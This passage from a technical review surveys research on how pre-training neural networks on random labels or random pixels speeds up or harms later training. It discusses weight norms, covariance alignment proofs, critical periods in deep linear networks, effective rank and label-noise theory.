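where $\kappa$ is how closely the output layer matches the old labels, $C$ is the number of classes, $z_{in}$ is the unit's input for image $n$, and $\varphi$ is the activation function. The factor $K_n$ is positive when the layer's own inputs are, as with raw pixel values. For a ReLU, $\varphi'(z)\varphi(z)$ is simply $\max(z, 0)$, so the push is never upward. In small networks trained on MNIST digits, the formula predicted the direction of the push for at least 90% of units with most activation functions. But it accounted for only 13% to 60% of the size.

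The effect built up until the network could not learn. By tasks 31 to 50, an MLP with two hidden ReLU layers averaged 11.3% accuracy on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, barely better than guessing. Nakatsuka and Kubo measured accuracy on each batch just before the network learned from it. In another group of networks, they subtracted the average from each layer's inputs and suppressed the bias terms, which blocks the main routes for the downward push. Those networks still averaged 99.03% in tasks 181 to 200.

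They also changed the gradients of one hidden layer while keeping its outputs the same. Restoring the gradients from early in the sequence raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 points, depending on the set-up. Giving the layer its late gradients instead lowered accuracy by 6 to 68 points. This is strong evidence that the lost gradients cause the slowdown.

These results may be compatible with the faster memorisation that Pondenkandath and colleagues saw after reshuffling. A single change of labels may switch off few units, while the early layers keep whatever was useful. After dozens of changes, the inactive units have accumulated. Normalisation layers would re-centre each unit's input and probably counteract the drift, but Nakatsuka and Kubo's main networks had none.

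### Epochs saved per epoch of pre-training

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured how large the speed-up is. They trained a network with six convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Its training accuracy follows an S-shaped curve from 10% to 100%, roughly

$$\text{accuracy}(t) \approx 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{-(t - t_0)/s}},$$

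where $t$ is the time in epochs and $s$ sets how gradually the curve rises. The midpoint $t_0$ is the time when the network has 55% of the labels right, and they use it as the measure of training time. A lower $t_0$ after pre-training means that pre-training helped.

The researchers saved the network at many points during pre-training and trained each saved copy on a new set of random labels. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each epoch of pre-training reduced $t_0$ by about one epoch. This held for four different sets of pre-training labels. When they pre-trained on half of the images and then trained on the other half, each epoch of pre-training reduced $t_0$ by slightly more than one epoch.

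An epoch on the first-stage random labels is about as useful as an epoch on the second-stage labels until the network has nearly finished memorising them. This is surprising because the two sets of labels are unrelated. The pre-training has no practical value here, since making it longer doesn't shorten the total training time.

Pre-training on images whose pixels were independent random colours reduced $t_0$ by more than one epoch per epoch of pre-training at first, so for the first few epochs, training on noise was more efficient than training on the task itself. The gain then levelled off and shrank slightly. Natural images evidently aren't necessary for a speed-up, but the steady gain seems to need the same kind of images in both stages.

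*Memorization in image classification* has a related result from a single training stage. The study trained convolutional networks on fractions of CIFAR-10 and counted the epochs until they had fitted 95% of the training labels. For a training set of $n$ images, the count was close to

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

With random labels, $a$ was 34.7 and $b$ was about 75,000. The network therefore needed about 59 passes to memorise 3,125 images but only 36 to memorise all 50,000. Memorising some images makes it easier to memorise others, even though the labels share no pattern. With true labels, $a$ fell to 10.3, but $b$ was nearly the same. It was also nearly the same with random pixels.

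One can interpret $b$ as a fixed start-up phase of about 75,000 image presentations, which a network needs whatever the task. A pre-trained network would already have completed it. But this phase lasts only one and a half epochs on CIFAR-10, and Yu and Guth's network kept gaining for much longer, so most of the speed-up must have another source.

### Changing the labels or the images during pre-training

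Yu and Guth also tested whether the pre-training task has to stay the same from one epoch to the next. When they drew new random labels for the images after every epoch, the speed-up disappeared, and $t_0$ was consistently higher than without pre-training. When they drew new random pixels after every epoch, the speed-up shrank but remained. In that run the network never saw the same image twice, and its training accuracy never rose above chance.

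They suggest that new labels conflict with what the network learned in the previous epoch, because the same picture now has a different class. New noise images avoid this conflict because no picture repeats. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In both runs, the network can do no better on unseen data than to give every class the same probability, so it learns nothing lasting from the labels. The experiment doesn't explain what the network gains from constantly seeing new noise.

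Damian and colleagues improved their networks' test accuracy by changing only some of the labels during main training, but they did not measure training speed.

### How much of the speed-up is weight size

Yu and Guth tested which pre-trained weights speed up later training by keeping one kind at a time and resetting the others to their initial values. Keeping only the convolutional layers or only the last layer preserved a substantial part of the speed-up, while keeping only the batch normalisation scales and offsets preserved almost none.

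The kinds of weight had grown by very different factors during pre-training:

| Weights | Growth in norm, random labels (45 epochs) | Growth in norm, random pixels (15 epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 1.05 times | 1.01 times |
| Convolutional layers | 1.14 times | 1.19 times |
| Last layer | 23.70 times | 14.40 times |

Yu and Guth then rescaled the retained weights to their initial norm. The last layer's contribution disappeared, so it had come from the norm of the layer's weights and not from anything specific it had learned. After random-label pre-training, the convolutional layers contributed almost as much as before rescaling. After random-pixel pre-training, their contribution shrank but did not disappear.

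Lyle and colleagues' formula, in which larger weights lower the effective learning rate, applies to layers followed by normalisation. It does not apply to the last layer, whose output is not normalised. The error signal passes back through the last layer's weights to reach the rest of the network, so if those weights are 24 times larger, the earlier layers get gradients roughly 24 times larger for the same error.

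Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, proved a version of this for a simple network that learns a parity task, in which each input is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s and the label is the product of two of them. The output of each hidden unit depends on its input weights $w$ and one output weight $a$ through $\tfrac{1}{2}a(w \cdot x)^2$. Their argument goes in steps:

1. The gradient of $w$ is proportional to $a$, which starts very small in a wide network, so $w$ learns slowly.
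2. In a small sample of $N$ examples, even random labels correlate slightly with the inputs by chance. This gives $a$ a gradient of about $1/\sqrt{N}$.
3. Training on the random labels therefore makes $a$ grow, and $w$ learns faster once the true labels arrive.

Experiments with small MLPs agreed with the theory. The speed-up depended on the size of the first dataset, with smaller datasets giving faster growth, but hardly at all on whether the labels were true or random. Choosing a suitable initial size or a separate learning rate for each layer could remove most or all of the difference. These tasks are artificial, but they show that random-label pre-training can speed up a network without teaching it anything about the data.

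The experiments on images vary in how well they exclude this effect. Pondenkandath and colleagues did not control for it. Maennel and colleagues removed it from VGG16 and the small networks by rescaling the layers and replacing the output layer, and those networks still often trained faster. Yu and Guth's one-for-one exchange rate comes from the complete pre-trained network, with its enlarged last layer, so it combines the effect of size with whatever the convolutional layers learned. Maennel and colleagues attribute the speedup that remains after rescaling to covariance alignment, but Yu and Guth found that alignment explains only some of it.

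Yu and Guth's results come from one architecture and one dataset. The later task was always another set of random labels, and they measured only training accuracy, so the results don't show whether this pre-training would speed up learning of the true classes or improve test accuracy. They repeated the main experiment with four sets of labels but treated the rescaling tests as demonstrations, without averaging over several runs.

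### Starting from a language model

Pre-training on data as unrelated to images as text also makes random image labels easier to fit. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, trained GPT-2-medium, a language model with 355 million weights, to classify images. They cut each image into patches, added a new input layer for the patches, and kept the rest of the architecture. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the network reached 93.9% training accuracy when it started from the weights learned on text, and 34.2% when it started from random weights.

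The gap of almost 60 points probably exaggerates the benefit. Both networks trained for 400 epochs in batches of 64, or about 312,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues' MLP with 1.2 million weights fitted over 99% of random CIFAR-10 labels, and the convolutional networks in *Memorization in image classification* fitted 95% in about 36 epochs. A network with 355 million weights has ample capacity for the task, so a result of 34.2% after 400 epochs suggests that the training settings worked poorly for a randomly initialized network.

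Luo and Shen's other results support this. Starting from random weights, the same network fitted 65.9% of random labels on CIFAR-100 and 94.2% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. It did worst on the dataset with the fewest classes. Two larger language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, fitted 84% to 92% of the labels when they started from random weights and 92% to 98% when they were pre-trained on text. The gap was never more than 10 percentage points.

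Luo and Shen did not rescale the weights. They found that weights trained on text include many more extreme values than weights trained on images, so weight size may explain some of the difference here as well. Training only the first five layers and keeping the language model's weights in the rest gave 96.5% accuracy on the random CIFAR-10 labels, slightly more than training all the layers. Training only the last layer gave 43.1%.

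Luo and Shen report that networks fitted to random labels reach a test accuracy of 6.3% when they start from weights trained on text and 2.5% when they don't, both below the 10% expected from guessing. They point out that random labels carry no information about the classes, which would explain an accuracy of 10% but not one consistently below it.

They did the random-label training on TinyImageNet rather than CIFAR-10, and measured later accuracy on true labels only with a linear probe on frozen features. The probe reached 62.7% on CIFAR-10 without the random-label stage, 74.2% when that stage started from random weights, and 82.3% when it started from language weights. Random labels seem to have improved the features, raising probe accuracy by 11.5 points, whereas they made the features worse in the MNIST experiment of Umar and colleagues. The comparison covers only three of the four combinations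 of language pre-training and random-label training, so it can't completely separate their contributions.

Luo and Shen also compared several kinds of label-free pre-training on a subset of ImageNet, using the same architecture and training budget. Linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 33.4% after random-label training that started from language weights and 32.2% after rotation prediction. DINO reached 62.2%, but with a different architecture and training recipe.

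Luo and Shen did not run full main training on the true CIFAR-10 labels after the random-label stage, so their experiments don't show whether faster memorisation leads to better final accuracy. They did train both versions of GPT-2-medium directly on the true labels. The version that started from language weights reached 87.1% test accuracy and the other reached 86.0%, a gap of about one point, compared with almost 60 points when fitting random labels.

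## Proofs and weight-replacement tests of what is carried over

Random-label pre-training seems to speed up later training partly by changing the covariance of the weights, which describes the directions in which a layer's filters vary and how much they vary in each. Maennel and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the first layer's weights come to vary along the same directions as the images. In a small network, new random filters with the learned covariance trained about as fast as the pre-trained filters. Yu and Guth found that covariance explains only part of the gain in a deeper network. Theories of how pre-training does harm are less complete, and the clearest ones concern linear networks.

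### The alignment theorem

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so small patches vary a lot in overall brightness and much less in fine contrasts. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ of the patches describes this variation. Its eigenvectors are axes along which the patches' variations are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues $\sigma_i^2$ are the variances along those axes.

Proposition 1 of Maennel and colleagues assumes that:

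1. The inputs to the first layer are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_x$. In a convolutional layer, the patches must also not overlap and must be independent of one another.
2. The initial weights have no preferred direction, as with standard Gaussian weights.
3. The labels are random and independent of the inputs.

Now train for any number of steps and pick one unit of the first layer at random. Its weight vector $w$ then satisfies

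$$\mathbb{E}[w] = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Sigma_w = \mathbb{E}[ww^T] \text{ is aligned with } \Sigma_x,$$

where "aligned" means that every eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$ is also an eigenvector of $\Sigma_w$. The averages run over all possible starting weights, images and labels. The learning rate, the number of random classes and the layers above the first make no difference.

### Why it is true in two dimensions

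Suppose each input has two uncorrelated numbers, $x_1$ with variance 4 and $x_2$ with variance 1. Take any training run and build its mirror image:

1. Flip the sign of $x_1$ in every example. A Gaussian is symmetric around zero, so the flipped dataset is exactly as likely as the original. The labels are random, so they fit the flipped inputs as well as they fitted the old ones.
2. Flip the sign of the first weight $w_1$ of every unit at the start. This start is also exactly as likely as the original.
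3. Each unit receives only the sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The two flips cancel, so every output and every error is the same as before.
4. SGD moves the weights by a multiple of the input. The change in $w_1$ therefore has the opposite sign in the mirrored run, while the change in $w_2$ is the same.

For instance, let $w = (0.5, 0.3)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, and suppose the step subtracts $0.1x$. The unit receives 1.3, and its new weights are $(0.3, 0.2)$. In the mirrored run, $w = (-0.5, 0.3)$ and $x = (-2, 1)$, so the unit again receives 1.3, and its new weights are $(-0.3, 0.2)$. The two runs remain mirror images at every later step.

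So for every run that ends with $(w_1, w_2)$, an equally likely run ends with $(-w_1, w_2)$. The products $w_1w_2$ cancel in pairs, and $\mathbb{E}[w_1w_2] = 0$. The same argument gives $\mathbb{E}[w_1] = 0$, and flipping the other axis gives $\mathbb{E}[w_2] = 0$. The covariance of the weights is therefore

$$\Sigma_w = \begin{pmatrix} \tau_1^2 & 0 \\ 0 & \tau_2^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the weights vary along the data's own axes. The full proof repeats the argument with every rotation and reflection that leaves the data distribution unchanged. If both variances were equal, any rotation would qualify, which would force $\tau_1 = \tau_2$.

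The proof also covers momentum and weight decay, which treat all directions alike. Maennel and colleagues say it covers Adam too, but this looks like a mistake. Adam scales each weight's step separately, so a rotated run would not generally remain a rotated copy of the original.

The theorem doesn't establish any effect on training speed. It also holds at step zero, when the weights vary equally in all directions and are trivially aligned with any data. Pre-training can help through alignment only if it makes $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ unequal, and the symmetry argument doesn't determine their sizes.

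### Measuring alignment on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 violates the assumptions, since its patches are not Gaussian and overlap in most networks. Maennel and colleagues therefore measured how far the weights of real networks are from alignment. Comparing the angles between eigenvectors doesn't work well when two variances are similar, because a sample of weights then barely determines the directions of the axes. A sample of 100 weight vectors gives these directions to within about 4 degrees when the variances are 4 and 1, but the error is around 60 degrees when they are 1.1 and 1.

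Their misalignment score avoids this problem by asking how easily one could tell the weights' covariance from the nearest aligned one. If the data have $d$ distinct variances with eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$, the score is

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sqrt{(v_i^T \Sigma_w v_i)(v_i^T \Sigma_w^{-1} v_i)} - d.$$

In the two-dimensional example, the score reduces to $2\left(1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2} - 1\right)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $w_1$ and $w_2$. It is 0 when the weights are uncorrelated, 0.31 at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.6 at 0.9. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the score.

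They trained a network with one convolutional layer on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. The score stayed much smaller than the score for randomly chosen axes. This was also true with the correct labels, which the theorem doesn't cover. They suggest this is because a 3x3 patch is nearly independent of the class of the whole picture, so even true labels are almost random relative to the first layer's input.

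In another experiment, the researchers trained 70 wide ResNets on random labels and pooled their first-layer filters. Each main direction of the filters matched either one data direction or a mixture of two. Individual filters showed no obvious pattern, so this structure is easy to miss by eye. However, only the leading directions were measurable. Between two separate groups of 30 networks, the first direction agreed almost perfectly (0.97, where 1 is identical), but the eleventh and twelfth agreed only at about 0.6.

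### A map from data variance to weight variance

Given alignment, the learned covariance of the first layer comes down to one number per data direction. Maennel and colleagues collect these numbers in a function $f$, which takes the spread of the data along an axis and returns the spread of the weights along it:

$$f(\sigma_i) = \tau_i = \sqrt{v_i^T\Sigma_w v_i}.$$

In their experiments $f$ tended to rise and then fall, so the weights varied most along directions in which the input had moderate variance. They have no proof of this, but offer two reasons. Directions with more variance produce larger gradients, so the weights grow faster along them. But if the weights also grew along a direction with very large variance, that direction would dominate the layer's output, and training seems to counteract this.

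The second reason can be seen in the variance of a unit's input, which is on average $\sum_i \tau_i^2\sigma_i^2$. In the two-dimensional example, the first direction would supply 80% of this variance if the weight variances were equal, 94% if $\tau_1$ were twice $\tau_2$, and 50% if $\tau_1$ were half $\tau_2$. The variances of real patches are more uneven. For 5x5 patches of CIFAR-10, the largest is 12.3 and the second largest is 1.45.

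The rising or the falling part can be missing. With Gaussian inputs and two hidden layers, they got all three shapes:

| Input dimension | Data variances | Units in first layer | Training examples | Shape of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 1.9 | 2,048 | 10,000 | Falls |
| 30 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 2,048 | 10,000 | Rises, then falls |
| 30 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 256 | 2,000 | Rises |

The width and the number of examples both changed between the last two rows, so it is unclear which one removed the fall.

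On CIFAR-10 the curve has the same general shape but is rougher. To find out why, they moved from the ideal case to real images in steps, starting with Gaussian patches that did not overlap. The curve changed little when the covariance depended on the position in the image, or when they used real patches shuffled between images. It first changed noticeably with intact images, where neighbouring patches are related, and it changed more when the filters overlapped. Assuming Gaussian inputs therefore seems harmless here, but assuming independent patches does not.

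### Replacing the filters

To test whether the covariance causes the speed-up, Maennel and colleagues threw away the trained filters and kept only their covariance. They used a network with one convolutional layer of 64 filters and one hidden dense layer:

1. Train the network on 10,000 images with random labels.
2. Compute the covariance of the first-layer filters.
3. Draw 64 new filters from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance and mean zero, and give every other layer new random weights.
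4. Train on 10,000 other images and compare with a network that keeps the real pre-trained filters.

With weight norms matched, the two training curves were almost indistinguishable for both true and random labels. In this small network, what any particular filter learned apparently doesn't matter, as long as the filters as a group have the right covariance.

A second test skipped pre-training entirely. For a network with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each, the researchers built the first layer from the 16 directions in which image patches vary most, with hand-chosen sizes that made the largest one smaller. They then passed the images through this layer, found the 16 main directions of its outputs, and built the second layer from those, and likewise the third. These are the accuracies with true labels after they had replaced all three layers:

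| Starting weights of the three layers | Training, 100 iterations | Test, 100 iterations | Training, 1,000 iterations | Test, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 31% | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| 16 main directions, hand-chosen sizes | 41% | 40% | 68% | 56% |
| 16 main directions, equal sizes | 44% | 43% | 68% | 59% |
| 16 directions, skipping the largest | 27% | 26% | 62% | 59% |
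| 16 smallest directions | 15% | 15% | 47% | 44% |
| Real pre-training on random labels | 41% | 39% | 78% | 57% |

The constructed filters raised test accuracy by 9 points at 100 iterations but by only 3 at 1,000, so they mostly made learning faster at the start. Maennel and colleagues conclude that these filters perform as well as pre-training. This holds for test accuracy at both points and for training accuracy at 100 iterations, but by 1,000 iterations the pre-trained network's training accuracy was 10 points higher. Random-label pre-training must therefore leave something useful in these layers that the constructed filters don't capture.

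They also write that choosing other directions gives worse results than ordinary random weights. This holds at every point for the smallest directions. The network that skipped the largest directions was behind the random start at 100 iterations, but at 1,000 it was ahead, with test accuracy as high as any in the table. Differences of two or three points could be due to chance, because the researchers don't report the spread between runs for this test.

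### Separating covariance from the rest of the weights

Yu and Guth ran a similar test on all six convolutional layers of a larger network at once. They wrote each layer's weights as a matrix $W$ with one row per filter and factorised it as

$$W = USV^T.$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the layer's input, $S$ contains the strength of the weights along each direction, and $U$ determines how each filter combines them. For $n$ filters, the covariance is $\frac{1}{n}W^TW = \frac{1}{n}VS^2V^T$, which depends on $S$ and $V$ but not on $U$. One test therefore kept $S$ and $V$ from pre-training and took $U$ from the initial weights, while another kept the pre-trained $U$ and reset $S$ and $V$.

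Changing a layer also alters the next layer's inputs. To correct for this, they found the rotation that best matched each modified layer's outputs to the original outputs and built it into the next layer's weights. They then reset the last layer and the normalisation parameters and trained on new random labels.

Resetting the covariance removed the whole gain. Keeping only the covariance preserved part of the gain, provided the researchers used the rotation step. For roughly the first ten epochs of pre-training, keeping only the covariance gave a larger speed-up than keeping the full convolutional weights. After that, the gain from the covariance levelled off, while the gain from the full weights kept growing. The figures are averages over three runs, and pre-training on random pixels gave similar results.

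The same pattern appears in the three-layer test by Maennel and colleagues, where the constructed filters kept up at first and then fell behind. The part of the effect that the covariance does not reproduce probably has to do with depth, because the covariance reproduced nearly everything in the network with one convolutional layer. It may depend on coordination between particular filters in successive layers, which a random $U$ would destroy even after a rotation. Yu and Guth leave the question open.

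### The problem with random pixels

Random pixels are the hardest case for the first-layer explanation. Yu and Guth drew every pixel independently from the same uniform distribution, so a patch varies almost equally in every direction. Normalising each colour channel by its own constant makes the variance differ slightly between the three channels.

For data with exactly equal variance in all directions, the alignment theorem forces the weights to have equal variance in all directions too. The map $f$ shrinks to a single point:

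$$\Sigma_x = \sigma^2 I \;\Rightarrow\; \Sigma_w = \tau^2 I.$$

The initial weights already have a covariance of this form, and rescaling the pre-trained weights to their original norm makes $\tau$ the same as well. Drawing new first-layer filters from the learned covariance would then be the same as drawing ordinary random weights. Pre-training on random pixels nevertheless sped up later training on photographs, and some of the gain in the convolutional layers remained after rescaling, although by this reasoning the first layer should have learned nothing that helps with photographs.

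Even if the pixels are independent, deeper layers could still learn a covariance that is useful for photographs. Overlapping filters share some pixels, so neighbouring outputs are correlated, and ReLU units make the outputs non-negative. The second layer's inputs therefore have preferred directions, which come from the architecture and the initial weights. Yu and Guth replaced all six layers together, so their experiment can't show which layers produced the gain. Replacing one layer at a time would test whether the deeper layers contribute.

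The theorem also holds only approximately here, because it concerns averages over many runs, and a single layer of 128 filters can have preferred directions by chance. But there is no reason to expect these to match those of photographs, so they are unlikely to explain a consistent speed-up.

Yu and Guth conclude that covariance alignment cannot account for every case, since it assumes the same image distribution in both stages. The objection is fair, but covariance still plays some role, because keeping it preserved part of the gain in their own random-pixel experiment.

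### Critical periods in deep linear networks

Alignment can explain why pre-training might help, but not why it sometimes does lasting damage. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) studied the damage in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in sequence. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently than a single matrix does.

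Their first model has two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. Each pathway has depth $D$, and the network has to learn several features of different strengths. For a feature of strength $S$, let $K_a$ and $K_b$ be the parts that the two pathways have learned so far. If all the layers of a pathway have equal strength, the equations reduce to

$$\frac{dK_a}{dt} \propto K_a^{\,2-2/D}\,(S - K_a - K_b),$$

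and likewise for $K_b$. The bracket is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned, so learning stops for both once they cover it together. The factor in front makes the stronger pathway grow faster. When one pathway is twice as strong as the other, it grows equally fast at depth 1, twice as fast at depth 2 and 2.8 times as fast at depth 4. A small head start therefore matters more in a deeper network.

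Blocking one pathway early gives the other a head start. In a four-layer network, blocking pathway B for the first 150 epochs left pathway A with all the features. Blocking it mid-training affected only the weaker features, which the network had not yet learned, and blocking it late had almost no effect. When the researchers also permanently removed one feature from the open pathway, the blocked pathway later learned only that feature. This matches a classic animal experiment in which damage to part of the good eye's retina let the deprived eye take over that part.

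*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes these critical periods to winner-take-all competition after an artificial defect in half of the network, and distinguishes them from a general loss of the ability to learn. This objection applies to the two-pathway model, where the blocked pathway loses the competition but the whole network always ends up with the same function, so accuracy does not fall.

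### A first task with too many features

Kleinman and colleagues' second model does measure generalisation, and it is closer to pre-training on random labels. The network sees 2,000 entries of a 100 by 100 table of numbers and has to fill in the rest. The table has rank 5, meaning that five underlying patterns generate all 10,000 entries. The researchers first trained the network on a different table, of rank 10, and then for 30,000 epochs on the rank-5 table, with a constant learning rate and no noise from batches.

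A deep linear network that starts from small weights learns strong patterns quickly and weak ones very slowly, so it tends to find a solution with few patterns. Started from small random weights, a network of depth 3 had an average squared error of 0.0001 per entry, against 0.053 at depth 2 and 0.795 at depth 1. Pre-training can spoil this advantage:

- A long first stage on the rank-10 table increased the final error at depths 2 and 3, and more so at depth 3. Depth 1 was unaffected, since its error was poor anyway.
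- A first stage on a table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm.
- If the task changed early, before the network had learned many patterns, it still found a low-rank solution. If it changed late, the extra patterns stayed.
- With 3,000 or 4,000 visible entries, the network recovered fully even after a long first stage.

The number of visible entries explains the last result. A 100 by 100 table of rank 10 has about 1,900 free numbers, and one of rank 5 has about 975. With 2,000 visible entries, a network that uses ten or more patterns has nearly enough freedom to fit any values in those entries, so fitting the data does not require it to discard the extra patterns. With 4,000 entries, the extra patterns produce errors that training can correct.

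Kleinman and colleagues also gave the network 1,000 entries of the final table and later the other 500. Long training on the first 1,000 raised the final error, which resembles the warm-start gap that Ash and Adams found on CIFAR-10.

This is good evidence that critical periods don't require a falling learning rate, inactive ReLU units or vanishing gradients, because the model has none of them. Those factors may still matter on CIFAR-10, where restarting the learning rate removed most of the damage from blur. The model also doesn't fit blur well, because a blurred photograph contains fewer patterns than a sharp one, and a simpler first task was harmless in the table experiment. The network trained on blurred images may have needed extra features to memorise images it could no longer recognise, but the linear model doesn't include this effect.

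### Rank under true and random labels

Random labels fit the harmful case better, because memorising them does seem to need more directions. In the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues and tracked how many directions each weight matrix used. The measure is the effective rank. If a matrix has singular values $s_1, \dots, s_R$ (the strengths of its separate directions) and $p_i$ is the share of $s_i$ in their sum, then

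$$\text{effective rank} = -\sum_{i=1}^{R} p_i \log p_i.$$

It is 0 when the matrix uses a single direction and $\log R$ when it uses all directions equally. Yunis divides it by $R$ to compare layers over time.

An MLP fitted both true and random labels perfectly, but its inner layers had low rank with true labels and much higher rank with random ones. The leading directions of neighbouring layers also aligned with each other when the labels were true, while with random labels they aligned early in training and then became less aligned. A VGG network and an LSTM for speech-like sequences gave similar but weaker results, and the LSTM never fitted the random labels completely. Yunis suggests that images in one class share structure that a few directions can capture, whereas images grouped by random labels have no such shared structure.

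Together with the table-completion results, this suggests one reason why random-label pre-training can do damage. It would leave the inner layers with many directions that the true task doesn't need, and nothing would push plain SGD to remove them once it fits the data. This explanation still needs an experiment that tracks the rank of the same network through main training.

Yunis also found that pruning the smallest weights works much like keeping the strongest directions of each matrix. If random labels spread the weights over more directions, pruning would remove more of what the network uses. That might help explain why Frankle and colleagues' small subnetworks did so badly after long pre-training on random labels, though this too is untested.

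### Why a bad start can persist

The equations of Kleinman and colleagues also contain a quantity that training cannot change. Let $p$ be the strength of a pathway's last layer for one feature, and $q$ the strength of its earlier layers. Both grow at rates that keep

$$q^2 - p^2 = \text{constant}.$$

However long training lasts, the network keeps this trace of its initial weights. Weight decay breaks the rule. If it subtracts $\lambda$ times each weight per unit of learning rate, adding that term to the equations gives

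$$q^2 - p^2 \;\propto\; e^{-2\lambda\sum_k \eta_k}.$$

The exponent is twice the weight-decay clock of Das and colleagues, who support their clocks with a small model based on a conservation law. A clock of 0.94 would leave about 15% of the original difference, and a clock of 4.7 would leave less than 0.01%. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the starting weights still had a large influence at 0.94 and almost none at 4.7. Real networks have nonlinear units and normalisation, so the match may be partly luck.

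In Das and colleagues' low-learning-rate runs, the difference between starting scales was 26.5 points with plain SGD but only 4.3 with Adam. The Adam runs had no weight decay, so forgetting can also come from the way an optimiser rescales its steps.

These results concern the size of the starting weights, and there is less work on random-label starts. In *Learning from Setbacks*, Ravichandran, Dandi and colleagues (2023) contrast the harm that Liu and colleagues found with the benefits that Maennel and colleagues report, and ask when such a start leads to poor generalisation. They use deliberately minimal models to study hypotheses about the quality of the network's internal representation and complex structure in the data, among others.

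In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024), longer random-label pre-training of a two-layer network on 20,000 MNIST digits raised its final test error and its sensitivity to changes in the input. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) reports that, on simple low-dimensional datasets, networks pre-trained on random labels learned more complex boundaries between classes, which generalised worse. Both results are consistent with the tangled boundaries in Liu and colleagues' toy experiment, but neither shows which weights cause the harm.

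### What partly wrong labels teach

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a more detailed theory for labels that are wrong only some of the time. In its model, each example has two parts, a signal that depends on the class and a random pattern that doesn't. A small convolutional network learns to tell two classes apart, and each label is wrong with probability $\tau < 1/2$.

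The paper proves that training then has two stages. The network first learns the signal and classifies every example by its true class, including the wrongly labelled ones. Later, the individual patterns overtake the signal for some of the wrongly labelled examples, and the network memorises those examples. Once the training loss is small, the error on test examples that reuse patterns from the training set is at least half the flip rate, or at least 10% when 20% of the labels in each class are wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy saw a similar pattern in their experiments on partly shuffled labels, where test accuracy rose and then fell.

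The theorem excludes fully random labels, for a reason that is visible in the SGD update. A correctly labelled example pushes the weights towards the signal, and a wrongly labelled one pushes them away from it. Early on, the pushes have similar sizes, so their average is proportional to

$$(1-\tau) - \tau = 1 - 2\tau.$$

The average push falls to 0.6 of its full strength at a flip rate of 20% and to zero at 50%. With entirely random labels, the first stage should therefore disappear, leaving only memorisation. Any benefit would then have to come from the images themselves, as in the alignment theorem.

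### Pre-training in infinitely wide networks

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, worked out when pre-training on one task improves generalisation on another. Their equations are exact for infinitely wide networks and give a formula for the test loss in a simple linear case.

In that case the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and each task is to predict a number that depends on one direction in the input. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely the two tasks' directions agree, from 0 to 1. Let $\nu$, which is below 1, be the number of examples in the second task divided by the input dimension. Pre-training strengthens the network's response along the first task's direction by an amount $\chi$, which is larger when the features change more. The researchers then freeze the features and train only the output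 layer. With unlimited data for the first task, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{loss} = (1-\nu)\left[1 - \alpha^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\right)\right].$$

Without pre-training, the loss is $1-\nu$. If $\nu = 0.5$ and $\chi = 4$, pre-training cuts the loss from 0.50 to 0.06 when the two directions are the same, and to 0.39 when $\alpha = 0.5$. When the directions are unrelated, it doesn't change the loss. With unlimited data, pre-training therefore never raises the loss.

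When data are scarce, however, the network also strengthens directions that fit the first task only by chance, and pre-training can make the second task harder. Lauditi and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear tasks and on real image datasets.

Fully random labels would be an extreme case of this. They have no true direction, so the network strengthens only chance patterns, which in a high-dimensional input are almost unrelated to the real task. The theory would therefore predict little benefit and possible harm. It can't reproduce the benefit that Maennel and colleagues found, because its linear inputs vary equally in every direction, leaving no preferred directions for the weights to align with. A theory of both effects would need a limited number of images and inputs whose variance differs by direction, as in real image patches.

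Lauditi and colleagues found that when the first task had little data, letting the features change during the second task often worked better than keeping them fixed. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where networks recovered best from a bad start when the main training recipe moved their weights a long way.
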